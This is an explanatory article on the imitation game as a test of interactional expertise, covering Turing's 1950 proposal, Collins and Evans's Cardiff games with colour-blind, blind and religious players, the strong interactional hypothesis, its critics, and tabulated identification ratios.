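# The imitation game as a test of interactional competence: can a judge tell a practitioner from a pretender?

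## Turing's parlour game and the players in it

In an imitation game, a judge puts written questions to two hidden respondents and tries to tell from their written answers which one belongs to a group, such as nurses, physicists or the blind, and which is only posing as a member. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the game in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and most people know it as the Turing test. The sociologist Harry Collins later turned it back into a game between people, and from 2004 he and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans used it to find out how well outsiders can talk like insiders.

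### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. In Turing's example, the interrogator asks X about the length of X's hair, and X, if he is the man, might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. Turing thought the woman's best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can also insist that she is the woman, but this doesn't help her because the man can say the same. The interrogator therefore has to find questions that a woman and a man posing as one would answer differently.

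The players type their answers so that the judge cannot identify them by tone of voice. Turing wanted a teleprinter to connect the two rooms or, failing that, a go-between to repeat the messages.

He then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part as when a man and a woman play. This comparison is the closest Turing came in the paper to a standard for doing well. The machine has to match the interrogator's error rate in the game between the man and the woman, not a fixed percentage.

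Typed conversation also separates what people know from what their bodies can do. Turing saw no point in dressing a machine in artificial skin or marking it down for losing a beauty contest. In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the respondent declines, saying they could never write poetry. The interrogator then sets an addition sum, which the respondent gets wrong by a hundred after thirty seconds, and a chess problem. Respondents may brag about their strength or heroism as much as they like, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. The game therefore tests what people can say about an activity, not whether they can do it. This limit also applies when both hidden players are people.

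*Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) discusses a forerunner of the game, from a 1948 report in which Turing set a rather poor chess player against either another poor player or a "paper machine", a chess program that a human operator worked through by hand. Turing wrote that the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which he was playing, and added that he had tried a version of this himself. In a 1952 radio discussion he proposed another form, in which a jury questioned one hidden player at a time. He wanted jurors who were not experts on machines, but foresaw that they might call every player a machine without proper thought, to avoid the embarrassment of being taken in.

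### The forecast

In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers could be programmed to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He assumed a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some six thousand times that of the Manchester computer at the time.

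In other words, Turing expected the machine to fool such an interrogator at least three times in ten. If a machine only just met this forecast, interrogators would still identify it correctly seven times in ten, compared with five times in ten if they tossed a coin.

Turing offered the 70% and the five minutes as a prediction about the year 2000, but many readers have taken them as the rules of the test. In 2014, some claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed because it had fooled 33% of the judges in a competition. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing fixed neither the length of the game nor the number of times to play it before judging the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* likewise treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable, with values set only in the prediction. In the University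 of Southampton's *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls the prediction a throwaway remark.

Turing's later words may be the best evidence that he did not equate reaching the 70% figure with passing the test. In 1952 he predicted that a machine would need at least a hundred years to pass the unrestricted test, twice the time he had allowed in 1950 for reaching that figure. He may, however, have changed his mind in those two years.

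Turing left no protocol for the game, so anyone who wants to run it has to settle the practical questions themselves. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, reads the whole proposal as a thought experiment because Turing kept varying the conditions (the second respondent is a woman, then a man, then another machine) and never specified a controlled experiment.

### People in every part

Collins was running imitation games with people by the late 1980s. He tried and failed to show that women are better than men at spotting a man posing as a woman, as Collins and Evans recall in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015). They blame the failure partly on a crude design and partly on the choice of gender as the subject. Men and women probably imitate each other well, so any difference between the two sets of judges would be small and hard to measure. The series that began in 2004 started with colour-blind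 people and people with perfect pitch. By then Collins had long seen Turing's test as a measure of how well a person or a machine fits into a community's talk.

*The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) describes a basic game that has three players and takes about an hour. The **target group** is the community whose membership or expertise one player will imitate. The **non-pretender** belongs to the target group and answers as themselves. The **pretender** comes from outside it and tries to pass as a member. The **judge** decides which is which and, in the basic game, also writes the questions, typically six to eight. If someone else writes them, that person is the **questioner**. In Turing's parlour game, the target group is women, the man is the pretender and the woman is the non-pretender.

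Turing's interrogator could be a man or a woman, and for the machine version Turing had in mind an average person with no special knowledge. In the basic Cardiff game, by contrast, the judge belongs to the target group. A blind judge may notice at once that an answer about crossing a road is odd, whereas a sighted judge would have little idea what to look for.

The researchers encourage judges to ask about experiences that the judges think are peculiar to the group, and to ask questions that draw out examples, details or reasons. They discourage judges from trying to detect lying, because the aim is to assess how well each respondent understands the group's way of life. After each pair of answers, the judge records a guess, a confidence level and a reason, and does the same for the whole conversation at the end.

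### A short game, invented

Suppose the target group is nurses on general hospital wards. The judge has been a nurse for twelve years. The non-pretender is a nurse from a different hospital. The pretender has never worked in a hospital but has spent a fortnight studying a nursing textbook. The judge knows the other two as X and Y.

The first question is: "You have just taken over six patients for the night. What do you do in the first fifteen minutes?"

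X writes: "Walk round before I open a single chart. Is everyone breathing properly, is the oxygen set where the day nurse said it was, can they all reach the bell. I look longest at the one she told me was fine." Y writes: "I read the notes for all six patients and measure their vital signs. Then I begin the evening medication, starting with whoever is most seriously ill."

The judge leans towards X as the real nurse, without much confidence. Y's routine is defensible, and some nurses start with the notes.

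The second question is: "All of a patient's readings are normal. What would make you ring the doctor anyway?"

Y answers first this time: "New chest pain, breathlessness or confusion, or a worried family, because symptoms can appear before the readings change." X writes: "If he'd gone quiet, like somebody who has moaned about the food for three days and then stops. But I'd take another full set of readings before I rang, so that I had something to report, because 'he doesn't look right' won't get anyone out of bed at three in the morning."

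The judge decides with high confidence that X is the nurse and Y the pretender, and types this reason: "Nothing Y says is wrong. But Y has never had to make that phone call." The game is recorded as one correct guess.

Y would have done well on both questions in a written exam. The judge found no factual mistakes and had to rely on something textbooks mostly leave out, which is what it takes to persuade a tired doctor. A different pretender might have known this. A ward clerk who had sat at the nurses' station for ten years, listening to those calls and talking them over with the nurses at the end of a shift, could not put up a drip but might easily have written X's second answer. The judge would then have had a much harder choice.

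### What the players know

Collins and Evans have names for the differences between the nurse, the clerk and the reader of textbooks.

**Tacit knowledge** is knowledge that people acquire by taking part in a community and do not write down or state. Collins and colleagues mention the example of knowing how close to walk to strangers on a crowded pavement and on an empty one. Almost every adult gets this right where they grew up, but hardly anyone could state the distances.

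**Contributory expertise** is the ability to do what practitioners of a field do. This is close to what people usually mean by "expertise". A physicist who builds part of a detector for gravitational waves (faint ripples in space from distant cosmic events) has contributory expertise in gravitational-wave physics.

**Interactional expertise** is fluency in the language of a practice, which a person can have without being able to do the practice. The standard example is Collins, who writes in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016) that he spent about ten years from the mid-1990s going to most of the world's gravitational-wave conferences and writing constantly to friends in the field. By the late 1990s he could discuss their physics fluently and technically with the physicists, though he had never built any apparatus, done any of the calculations or added anything to the theory.

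Fluency of this kind takes years, and Collins does not think reading can replace the company of practitioners. Professionals ignore some journal papers that look like all the others, and an outsider in a library cannot tell which ones they are. Y was in that position in the invented game. The nurse has both kinds of expertise, since she can do the work and talk about it with colleagues. The clerk has a good deal of interactional expertise but no contributory expertise. Y has information about nursing but, in these terms, neither kind of expertise in it.

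### The order of work

The organiser of a game has five tasks, which are best done in order because early choices limit what the later tasks can achieve.

1. **Decide what a pass would show.** Whether somebody can talk like a nurse and whether a hospital should leave them alone with patients are separate questions, and typed answers bear directly only on the first.
2. **Choose the players.** The textbook reader and the ward clerk are both outsiders to nursing, but a game with one is a very different trial from a game with the other. The judge needs as much care as the pretender, since a judge who knows little about the target group can let a poor imitation through.
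3. **Run the game.** This means settling who writes the questions, how many there are, and how the answers reach the judge without giving away who sent them.
4. **Score it.** The organiser counts right, wrong and undecided verdicts and reads the reasons that the judges gave. A judge may be right for a bad reason, for instance because the pretender made more typing errors.
5. **Compare the score with chance.** The judge in the invented game was right, but with two respondents a judge who had read neither set of answers would also have been right half the time.

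## Deciding what a pass would show

In *Artificial Experts* (1990), Collins wrote that a Turing-type test shows how far a machine "can be located in an interactional network without strain". The network consists of people who talk to one another and notice when a remark is out of place. Collins asked how well the machine coped in their company, setting aside its innate ability. In the same passage, which Collins and Evans quote in their history of the idea, he pointed out that people judge one another in this way too. Many other readers have taken a pass in Turing's game as a sign of something inside the machine, such as intelligence or understanding.

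Nurses talk to every new colleague for a shift or two and find out whether the conversation runs smoothly. A judge in an imitation game does something similar with typed questions. On this reading, the result shows how well a respondent fits in with a particular group, and there is no such thing as passing in general. The ward clerk in the invented game might pass among ward nurses but fail among midwives.

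### How talk could be enough

Collins has to argue for his reading because many people suppose that someone who has never nursed cannot really understand nursing. His argument starts from a claim about who holds knowledge. The philosopher Peter Winch, in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), held that people's concepts and actions are two aspects of one thing. In one of his examples, an observer who had never heard of germs would find a surgeon's scrubbing a strange ritual, and the word "germ" would mean little in a country where no surgeon ever washed. Collins struggled with the book in 1968 and traces nearly all his later work to it.

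Winch explored what Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy meant for sociology. Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" for the ways of acting and talking that people share. Collins takes a form of life to belong to a group. A person acquires it by joining in, and anyone who becomes fluent in it is an expert in it. He therefore counts speaking English as an expertise, and says that a person can be as much an expert in astrology as in astronomy. Passing as an astrologer shows fluency among astrologers, which is not evidence about the influence of the planets. Collins and Evans admit that only a minority of philosophers accept this sociological reading of Wittgenstein. An organiser who rejects it can still run the game, but needs another account of what the score measures.

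In a 1996 review of a book by Hubert Dreyfus, Collins argued that an individual can have concepts without performing the actions that go with them, even if concepts and actions are two aspects of one thing. Dreyfus was a philosopher who had long argued that computers cannot be intelligent without bodies. Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it, and Dreyfus used chairs as an example. He argued that lions would not have the concept of a chair in the way that people do, because their knees do not bend as ours do. Collins answered that if people brought up a lion cub that was able to converse, it would learn to talk about chairs as they do, because it would learn the language from people who sit on them.

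A group needs both the practice and the language. Tennis talk could not exist without tennis players, but an individual can learn it from players without ever playing. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle. They also suspect that fluency without practice is parasitic, and that it would fade or become distorted if the talker lost touch with practitioners, though they say this still needs testing. If they are right, a pass shows fluency only at the time of the test, so an organiser should record the date.

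Collins and Evans use the word "understanding" for what questions and answers can reveal about a person's grasp of a practice. Talking with cyclists doesn't teach anyone to ride a bicycle, but this kind of understanding can still be substantial, as an argument from 2000 shows. Barry Barish was then director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves with instruments whose arms are four kilometres long. A disaffected scientist had complained that work on a 40-metre prototype had not taught the team enough about noise in the large detectors, and Collins put the complaint to Barish. Barish replied that the prototype was already quiet enough, because the new arms were a hundred times longer and the extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity.

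Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which builds up the laser light inside the instrument. It had not. The large detector would need more light, so it would have to run in a way the prototype had not fully explored. When asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration, Barish said "Of course," but argued that any such noise would be a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental obstacle.

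Collins had never built a detector, but he found a gap in the argument of the project's director, Barish, and made him address it. He did not conclude that he should have a say in the design. In *Gravity's Shadow* (2004), his book about the project, he wrote that Barish's judgement was the one that mattered, because Barish would act on it and had to take responsibility for it.

### The strong interactional hypothesis

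In 2007, Collins and Evans proposed the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that, in principle, a person who has learned only the language of a field can become so fluent that no test using language alone will tell them from a full practitioner. "In principle" allows for people who never get enough time or access, and "language alone" excludes any test in which the respondent has to do something.

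If the hypothesis is true, a good enough talker could answer any typed question as well as a practitioner, so the game cannot certify practical skill. If it is false, practitioners' answers contain something that a talker can never pick up, and a very good judge might find it. A pass in front of such a judge would then be some evidence of practical ability. Nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, so a hospital would be wise to assume that a pass is no evidence of a nurse's practical skill.

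### Whether fluency needs a body

The hypothesis grew out of a debate about computers. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that intelligence depends on having a body. The AI pioneer Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She was blind and almost totally disabled from birth, yet according to Sacks she spoke with complete fluency. Lenat concluded that a computer without a human-like body could become fluent too. Collins agreed with Lenat that an individual can learn a language without the usual body, but he shared Dreyfus's view that computers would not do so, because nobody can bring up a computer as a member of a society.

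Collins set out his full argument about bodies in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004). He accepted that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but argued that one member of the community can learn it without having that kind of body. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger thought Madeleine was a poor example because she had a body with a front and a back, which in their view made her fluency possible.

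In *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007) debated the role of the body. Selinger challenged Collins to show how something without a body could become fluent in any language. Collins accepted that he had shown less about the body's irrelevance than he had thought, but replied that Selinger's argument required only a vestigial body. He wanted researchers to find out whether and how the ability to become socialised declines as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus granted that both had a point, but still held that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

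By then the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Collins (2008) noted in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* that they all believed intelligence requires tacit knowledge, which nobody can acquire by formal means. Dreyfus stressed having a body, while Collins stressed living among speakers and suggested that the key might be how much of a body anyone needs to do that at all.

Madeleine's case cannot settle much. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks is not a reliable source on this point, because he did not set out to find out what she could and could not discuss.

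This dispute matters little in a game between people, because every human player has a body of some kind and learned to speak among other people, but it matters a great deal when the pretender is a machine. In his 2008 reply, Collins predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test unless someone found a way to embed it in lived social life, and he said that nobody had any idea how to do this. He has since qualified his agreement with Lenat, because Madeleine had a human brain, which evolved in a species that talks, and a computer has no such brain.

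In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) acknowledges startling improvements in how neural networks handle language, and grants that they might keep up with changes in human knowledge by learning from the internet. He objects that a system such as ChatGPT has no moral compass and produces fabrications as fluently as facts. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how the models gather data with how scientists build knowledge.

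Language models have now passed some versions of the game, so whether the 2008 prediction still holds depends largely on what "well-designed" means. Anyone defending the prediction can say that the machine passed a badly designed test. An organiser can guard against this by writing down, before the first game, what counts as a well-designed test.

### Why the hypothesis is hard to refute

If a pretender who has spent two years among physicists fails the game, talk may be unable to convey some part of physics, or two years may have been too short. If she passes, she may have learned it all from conversation, or she may also have watched experiments or helped to run a few. To refute the hypothesis, an experimenter therefore has to show that the people who failed had every opportunity to become fluent, and to confirm it, that the people who passed learned only from language. Collins and Evans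 say that both conditions are rare and hard to meet. They present the hypothesis as a bold conjecture, the philosopher Karl Popper's term for a daring claim put forward for researchers to try to refute.

Collins and Evans tried to refute their own claim with a series of games in which blind people pretended to be sighted. They expected to find the point at which talk alone would no longer be enough. In one exchange, printed in *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016), a sighted judge asked how accurately a person can judge the flight of a tennis ball, and whether anyone could tell a ball that touched the line from one that landed a millimetre or a centimetre out. The blind pretender answered that players are often badly placed to judge because they are not usually looking along the line, and that even a line judge could not tell a ball on the line from one a millimetre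 away. The breakdown that Collins and Evans expected did not appear.

These players had lost their sight in early childhood, and the judges had instructions to ask only about adult life. Collins and Evans argue that this particular player would not have come across tennis or millimetres while still able to see, and they claim only that the experiment gets close to the ideal. People blind from birth would be a harder test.

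In a footnote to their 2015 paper, Collins and Evans also concede that the hypothesis needs modification because some congenital conditions affect early brain development. They do not name the conditions or say how large the modification should be. They presumably think that if a condition alters the brain before a child has learned to talk, even a great deal of later conversation may not make up the difference. The hypothesis would then hold only for people whose brains developed in the usual way.

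The sharpest attack came from Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans who later spent a year working with Dreyfus. In *The Value of Practice* (2016), he and Francisco Lima distinguished between learning a practice from talk alone, from talk while seeing the work done, and by doing the work. They held that the type of immersion determines what a person can do and understand, and that there was "not a single example" of expertise gained from talk alone. Collins had passed as a gravitational-wave physicist only after years of visiting the sites.

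In reply, Collins and Evans distinguish what is efficient from what is necessary. Ribeiro and Lima had evidence that trainees found a visit to their future workplace helpful, which nobody doubts. A sociologist who wants to talk to physicists has to go where they are, and will see some apparatus in the process. It does not follow that the sociologist learned to talk to them by seeing the apparatus.

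They give the example of TAMA, a Japanese detector that suffered from unexplained noise. Many people blamed stray light bouncing off the inside of the tube that carried the laser beam. Collins's host in Tokyo told him this was wrong, because knocking or shaking the tube had no effect on the output. Collins later repeated this to Gary Sanders, the project manager of LIGO, and Sanders changed his mind. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself, but Sanders did not, and he learned a piece of physics from hearing about it.

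The example shows that people who already know a great deal of physics, or have spent years among physicists, can pass physical understanding to one another by talking. It does not show that someone could learn the whole field this way. There is still no example of that, and the games with blind players come closest. An organiser can at least record what each pretender has seen and done, and how long they have spent talking to practitioners. Without that record, neither a pass nor a failure is evidence of how people acquire interactional expertise.

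Ribeiro and Lima also argued that the game measures what judges do more than what pretenders do. Collins and Evans now agree that all three players contribute to the result, but they insist that an undetected pretender must still have produced plausible answers and got them from somewhere. Both points seem right. A pass means that a particular judge, asking particular questions, found no usable difference between two sets of answers, and weak questions make a pass easy.

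### Whether an interactional expert has to pass

Some critics accept the idea of interactional expertise but object to using the game to measure it. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, think that passing is almost certainly sufficient for interactional expertise, but that requiring a pass excludes too many people. Their main case is the AIDS activists whom the sociologist Steven Epstein studied. These activists learned the language of medical research by mixing with researchers, then challenged the belief that doctors must not prescribe a drug until trials have shown it is safe. For patients with a fatal illness and no effective treatment, a risky drug might do less harm than none. The researchers changed how they tested drugs.

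Plaisance and Kennedy doubt that the activists would have passed as medical researchers. Their critical stance might have given them away, and so might their way of speaking, which they had not learned at a university. Collins, by contrast, had a doctorate and an academic job, like the physicists. So the game may favour people who already resemble the experts. Some members of marginalised groups may also find the idea of "passing" oppressive. Plaisance and Kennedy prefer an early definition that Collins and Evans published in 2002, in which interactional expertise means enough expertise "to interact interestingly with participants" and to carry out a sociological analysis.

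Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, had already made the related complaint that Collins stretched the category to cover activists, sociologists, critics and journalists as though they all knew the same kind of thing. Plaisance and Kennedy quote them as saying that these people are valuable because they give practitioners a new understanding. On that view, a person may prove interactional expertise through a conversation that changes how both parties think, without having to pass as a practitioner.

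Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing an imitation game a requirement for having interactional expertise. They add that most of their own results could not support such a requirement, because they compare the pass rates of groups and do not measure what any one person can do. Tests of individuals are rare and messy. Even when Collins passed as a physicist, the organisers had to edit the dialogues to remove signs of personal style. When a real game is not possible, Collins and Evans suggest that people who claim interactional expertise imagine one, and ask themselves whether they could pass if the questions kept to the technical substance of the field and, if not, which questions they would fail.

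Collins and Evans refuse, however, to lower the standard to interesting conversation. They are thinking of the parents who believed that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) had caused their children's autism. Those parents cared deeply and had read a lot, but they had not spent time among the specialists, so they could not tell which published papers the specialists ignored. Collins and Evans think a definition loose enough to make these parents experts on vaccine safety would be worthless.

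Plaisance and Kennedy are right that a failure can have causes other than ignorance. Restricting the questions to technical matters would remove some of these causes, but not all. An activist who thinks the rules of drug trials are wrong, and answers accordingly, will stand out because of her beliefs, however well she understands the researchers. Players do well by giving answers that the target group would find normal, so an organiser looking for informed dissenters should use a different test.

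### The objection that passing is mimicry

The philosopher Mads Goddiksen (2014) distinguished interactional expertise from what he called imitational expertise, the ability to pass the game. According to Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, Goddiksen held that passing requires only answering as an expert would, whereas an interactional expert might attach different meanings to the terms and still deal successfully with the community. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte object that Collins and Evans created the concept of interactional expertise for people who do share the community's meanings. This objection settles how to use the term, but not whether someone could give the right answers without grasping the meanings. They also leave room for debate about how far the two abilities overlap.

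Philosophers of mind had raised the same worry about machines long before. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself in a locked room with a set of English rules for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the symbols by shape, as the rules direct, and returns answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any Chinese. He argued that a computer giving the same answers by running a program would understand no more than he did.

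Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a simpler device. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of a given length. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and types its next line. It would pass the test, but it plainly has no intelligence of its own. The list would be far too long to build, but Block's argument only required that the machine be possible, because he was attacking the view that intelligence is nothing more than giving the right answers.

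Collins's reading avoids part of this problem. If a pass measures how well something fits into a network of talkers, then Searle's room does fit in, as far as its correspondents can tell, whether or not anyone inside understands Chinese. Collins can also say that Block's machine would not fit in for long, because the community's talk would change and the machine's list would become outdated until someone who lived in the community revised it. But a judge in a single one-hour game cannot see that happen. Collins and Evans also speak of understanding, even if they mean the kind that conversation can test, and a critic who thinks that understanding is something more will say that they have changed the subject.

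The objection has much less force when the pretender is human. No one can memorise every possible conversation about nursing, so a person who gives good answers to questions she could not foresee very probably understands something about nurses' work. Rehearsal is a more realistic danger, because if the pretender has seen the questions beforehand or collected good answers from a nurse, a pass may show little more than a good memory. The organiser knows less about how a machine arrived at its answers, so the same score from a machine supports a weaker conclusion about understanding.

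### What a pass licenses

Suppose that competent judges from the target group ask searching questions and still do no better than guessing. The organiser may then conclude that:

- the pretenders can answer questions of that kind as members of the target group would, at the time of the game;
- pretenders who are people, and who had not seen the questions, have probably acquired a good deal of interactional expertise, though the result does not show whether it came from talk alone;
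- if they all come from one community, that community as a whole understands the target group well, even if some of its members do not.

The same result does not license the organiser to conclude that:

- a pretender can do the work;
- a pretender should make the group's decisions. Collins held his own in an argument about detector noise and left the decision to Barish;
- what the target group believes is true, since a good astrologer can be impersonated as well as a good astronomer;
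- a machine that passes understands its answers, or has learned them in the way that people do;
- people who fail the same game lack interactional expertise. They may have had the wrong accent on the page, or an opinion that the group does not share.

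## Choosing the judges and the pretenders

A pretender's pass is evidence of competence only if the judges would have caught a poor imitation, and a failure is evidence against it only if a good imitation could have got past them. An organiser can check both conditions by playing the game twice, with different people in the roles.

### The identify condition and the chance condition

Colour-blindness was one of the first subjects Collins and Evans tried. In the **identify condition**, a colour-blind judge questions a colour-blind person and a person with ordinary colour vision who is pretending to be colour-blind. Few people with ordinary vision have spent much time hearing colour-blind people talk about their lives, so the judge should be able to identify the pretender. In the **chance condition**, the judge and the non-pretender have ordinary colour vision and the pretender is colour-blind.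 Colour-blind people grow up hearing people with ordinary vision talk about colour, so the judge should do no better than guessing. The conditions are named for their predicted results, which may not occur.

Each condition serves as a control for the other. If Collins and Evans had run only the identify condition and the judges had succeeded, the reason could have been that people who lie for an hour always give themselves away, whatever they know. The chance condition tests that explanation, because its pretenders lie for just as long. If the researchers had run only the chance condition and the judges had ended up guessing, the reason could have been that the judges were lazy or that a few typed lines carry too little information. Those explanations are hard to defend when judges using the same method succeed in the identify condition.

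Researchers score both conditions with the identification ratio, which is 0 when judges do no better than guessing and 1 when they are always right. In *Imitaatiopeli vuorovaikutuksellisen asiantuntemuksen ja yhteiskunnallisten jakojen tutkimusvälineenä*, a Finnish article on the game as a research tool, Arminen and Simonen (2015) subtract the chance-condition ratio from the identify-condition ratio and treat the difference as a measure of how closed the target group is. A difference of 0 means that outsiders imitate the group as well as its members imitate outsiders, and 1 means that the group is completely closed.

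The control in the colour-blindness game is weaker than it looks, because moving from one condition to the other replaces the judge and the non-pretender as well as the pretender. If the judges do badly in the second game, the pretenders may have been more fluent, or the new judges may have had less information to work with. An organiser can avoid this ambiguity by keeping the judges' group the same and changing only the pretenders. For example, ward nurses could judge people who have read a nursing textbook and then, in a second set of games, ward clerks with ten years at the nurses' station. Any difference in the scores would then come from the pretenders. This only works if the organiser can find outsiders who have lived among the target group, which is one reason the researchers swapped whole groups instead.

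### Why the judge should belong to the target group

The judge has to notice when something in an answer is wrong, and an outsider often can't. In a 2013 game at the University of Helsinki, which Arminen and Simonen analysed, a judge who was an active Christian asked how Christianity showed in the respondents' everyday lives. The pretender, who was not religious, wrote about going to youth evenings at church to discuss life with other people. The judge led such evenings every week, and in the judge's parish young people mostly sang, played games and talked about ordinary things. The pretender had described a church youth evening as an outsider would imagine it, and a nonreligious judge might well have imagined the same.

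The genuine Christian had given a seemingly weaker answer to the same question. They wrote that their faith didn't necessarily show, except perhaps in their friends, their values and a certain trust in life. The judge found this natural and thought the other respondent was trying too hard.

In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) found that blind judges were clearly better than sighted judges at telling blind people from sighted pretenders, although the sighted judges also did better than chance.

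Judges who belong to the target group have less of an advantage when outsiders already know the group well. Collins looked for this kind of advantage in games with men and women in the late 1980s, but the games failed. Collins and Evans add that, with the improved design, both male and female judges can spot the pretender more often than chance. The choice of judge matters most when outsiders know little about the target group's life.

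Outsiders can be useful judges, but they test something different. A hospital worried about impostors on its wards might want to know whether patients could spot a fake nurse, and patients would then be the right judges. If the fake nurse passes, the hospital has learned something about patients, but very little about how much the impostor knows of nursing. This difficulty does not arise in the same way in Turing's game with a machine, because the target group is human beings and every human judge belongs to it.

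### What the Cardiff games found

The first experiments by Collins and Evans covered colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. Collins, quoted on the blog Anecdote, explains that the colour-blindness game was an attempt to demonstrate the strong interactional hypothesis. The games with blind players followed. Evans then used the method in a course on social research, which led to games on sexuality and religion. From 2011, a European grant of about 2.3 million euros paid for games in several countries.

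The table gives the identification ratios that Collins and Evans published in 2014, as Arminen and Simonen reproduce them.

| Subject | Identify condition | Chance condition | Difference (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-blindness | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Perfect pitch | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.7 |
| Blindness | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| Sexuality | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.4 |
| Religion | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.7 |
| Gender | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
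| Age | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.3 |

If every judge commits to an answer, a ratio of 0.86 means that about 93 guesses in 100 are right. A ratio of 0.33 means about 67, and a ratio of 0.05 means 52 or 53.

The blindness games produced the highest ratio in the table. Blind judges nearly always spotted a sighted person posing as blind, while sighted judges did only slightly better than chance at spotting a blind person posing as sighted. Researchers often convert the ratio into a pass rate, which is 100% when judges can only guess. On that scale, the blind pretenders scored 87% and the sighted pretenders 14%.

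The perfect-pitch games fit the predictions even more closely, with a ratio of 0.00 in the chance condition, but they are weaker evidence about learning from talk. A musician with perfect pitch who poses as someone without it only has to keep quiet about an ability, and has presumably known many people who lack it. A colour-blind person who poses as someone with ordinary vision has to write convincingly about distinctions they cannot see. The blind players had to do this for the whole visible world, so it is much more surprising that judges could hardly detect them.

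The identify ratio for colour-blindness is low. Colour-blind judges beat chance but made many mistakes. Colour-blindness affects a fairly small part of life, so a person with ordinary vision can perhaps imagine how a colour-blind person chooses socks or reads a map. Colour-blind people also have little reason to meet as a group and may never have compared experiences. A judge who knows only their own experience may reject a genuinely colour-blind person whose experience was different.

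For gender, the difference between the two conditions is small enough to be luck, and for age it is doubtful.

### Who has lived among whose talk

The pattern across these subjects arises because blind people acquire interactional expertise in being sighted without setting out to, while sighted people have little chance to acquire it in being blind. Blind people learn to speak from sighted parents, work with sighted colleagues and listen to programmes made for the sighted. Sighted people can easily go years without a long conversation with a blind person.

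Arminen and Simonen found the same tendency in the table as a whole. Members of minorities can usually pass as members of the majority, but majority members vary in how well they can pass as members of a minority. The same reasoning gives predictions for pairs of groups that are not in the table. For example, Times Higher Education's *Imitation of life* raises the question of whether black people who have always lived in a white world are better at passing for white than white people are at passing for black.

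Men and women grow up hearing each other talk, so on this account each should pass easily as the other, and they nearly do. Collins and Evans use the term "ubiquitous interactional expertise" for what such large groups know about each other's lives without sharing them. They think men and women could not coordinate their ordinary lives without it, and they expect to find less of it in societies that keep the sexes apart. Arminen and Simonen wrote that nobody had yet tested this.

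Gender is therefore a poor subject for an organiser who wants a clear result from a small number of games. Ratios of 0.16 and 0.10 correspond to roughly 58 and 55 right guesses in 100. An organiser would need over four thousand games in each condition to have a good chance of confirming a difference that small, but only a couple of dozen to confirm the difference in the blindness games.

### Judges who share nothing

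The immersion explanation is only about the pretender. The judges may also have more to judge by in one condition than in the other, and the Helsinki game on religion suggests that this matters a great deal.

Arminen and Simonen recruited the players for that game, and Collins's group supplied the software and stored the data. In the first stage, 20 students who described themselves as active Christians and 20 who described themselves as nonreligious questioned one another in real time. The Christian judges picked out the pretender 14 times, chose wrongly 4 times and were undecided twice. The nonreligious judges, who had to pick out a Christian posing as nonreligious, were right 8 times, wrong 6 times and undecided 6 times. These counts give identify ratios of 0.50 and 0.10. After later stages with many more players, the ratio was 0.65, close to the 0.68 from the Cardiff games on religion.

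Collins and Evans would say that Christians in a secular country hear nonreligious talk every day, while nonreligious people seldom hear Christians talking among themselves. Arminen and Simonen read the exchanges and came to doubt that this was the whole explanation.

The Christian judges asked good questions. One asked what grace meant to the respondents and whether anyone could misuse it. The genuine Christian answered that grace is undeserved love, and that people misuse it if they accept it without really wanting to put their lives right. The pretender reasoned that nobody can misuse grace because it comes only from God. This was a sensible guess for an outsider, but the judge was certain it was wrong. Another judge asked which event in the Bible Christianity could not do without. The genuine Christian admitted knowing the Bible rather badly but immediately named the resurrection, while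 the pretender chose Abraham's sacrifice of his son.

The nonreligious judges had no equivalent of grace or the resurrection, and they did not agree on whom they were looking for. One contrasted Christians with atheists. Another was looking for anyone who was not active in the church, and asked the respondents whether they had a particular reason for staying out of it. The genuine nonreligious player wrote that it costs money and isn't much use. The Christian pretender wrote that the church's message didn't strike home and that it didn't feel like "my thing". The judge thought the genuine answer came from a Christian who believed that all nonreligious people were extreme materialists.

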